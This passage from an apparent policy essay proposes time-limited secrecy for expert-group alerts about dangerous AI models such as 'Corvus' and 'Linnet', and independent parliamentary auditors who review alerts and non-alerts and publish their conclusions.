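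When the group sends an alert, it should therefore set a date for releasing it, perhaps a year ahead, and anyone who wants to keep it secret for longer should have to give reasons. Michael Imperiale, a former NSABB member, told a National Academies workshop that temporarily slowing access to dangerous information is an alternative to making it freely available at once. Others there worried that governments would keep information secret and not take countermeasures, so anyone requesting an extension should also have to say what officials have done with the time so far. The group could release most details about Corvus soon after its company had fixed the problem. The annex on Linnet might remain dangerous for many years, but the group could still release its votes and general reasoning.

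Someone outside the Commission also needs to read the secret material. Parliament could appoint two or three auditors with clearance to examine a sample of alerts every year. They would also need to see some cases in which the group decided against an alert, so that they could find missed dangers as well as false alarms. They would check whether the evidence supported each decision and whether officials had withheld each passage for safety or to avoid embarrassment. If members had written down probabilities before voting, the auditors could compare these with later test results, although it would take dozens of cases to learn much.

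The public would still have to trust the auditors, who could not publish their evidence either. They would be more credible if they could publish their conclusions without the Commission's approval, after a security check limited to dangerous details. The auditors should also be able to report that the group had missed a danger or that the AI Office had ignored a sound alert, even if they could not name the model.
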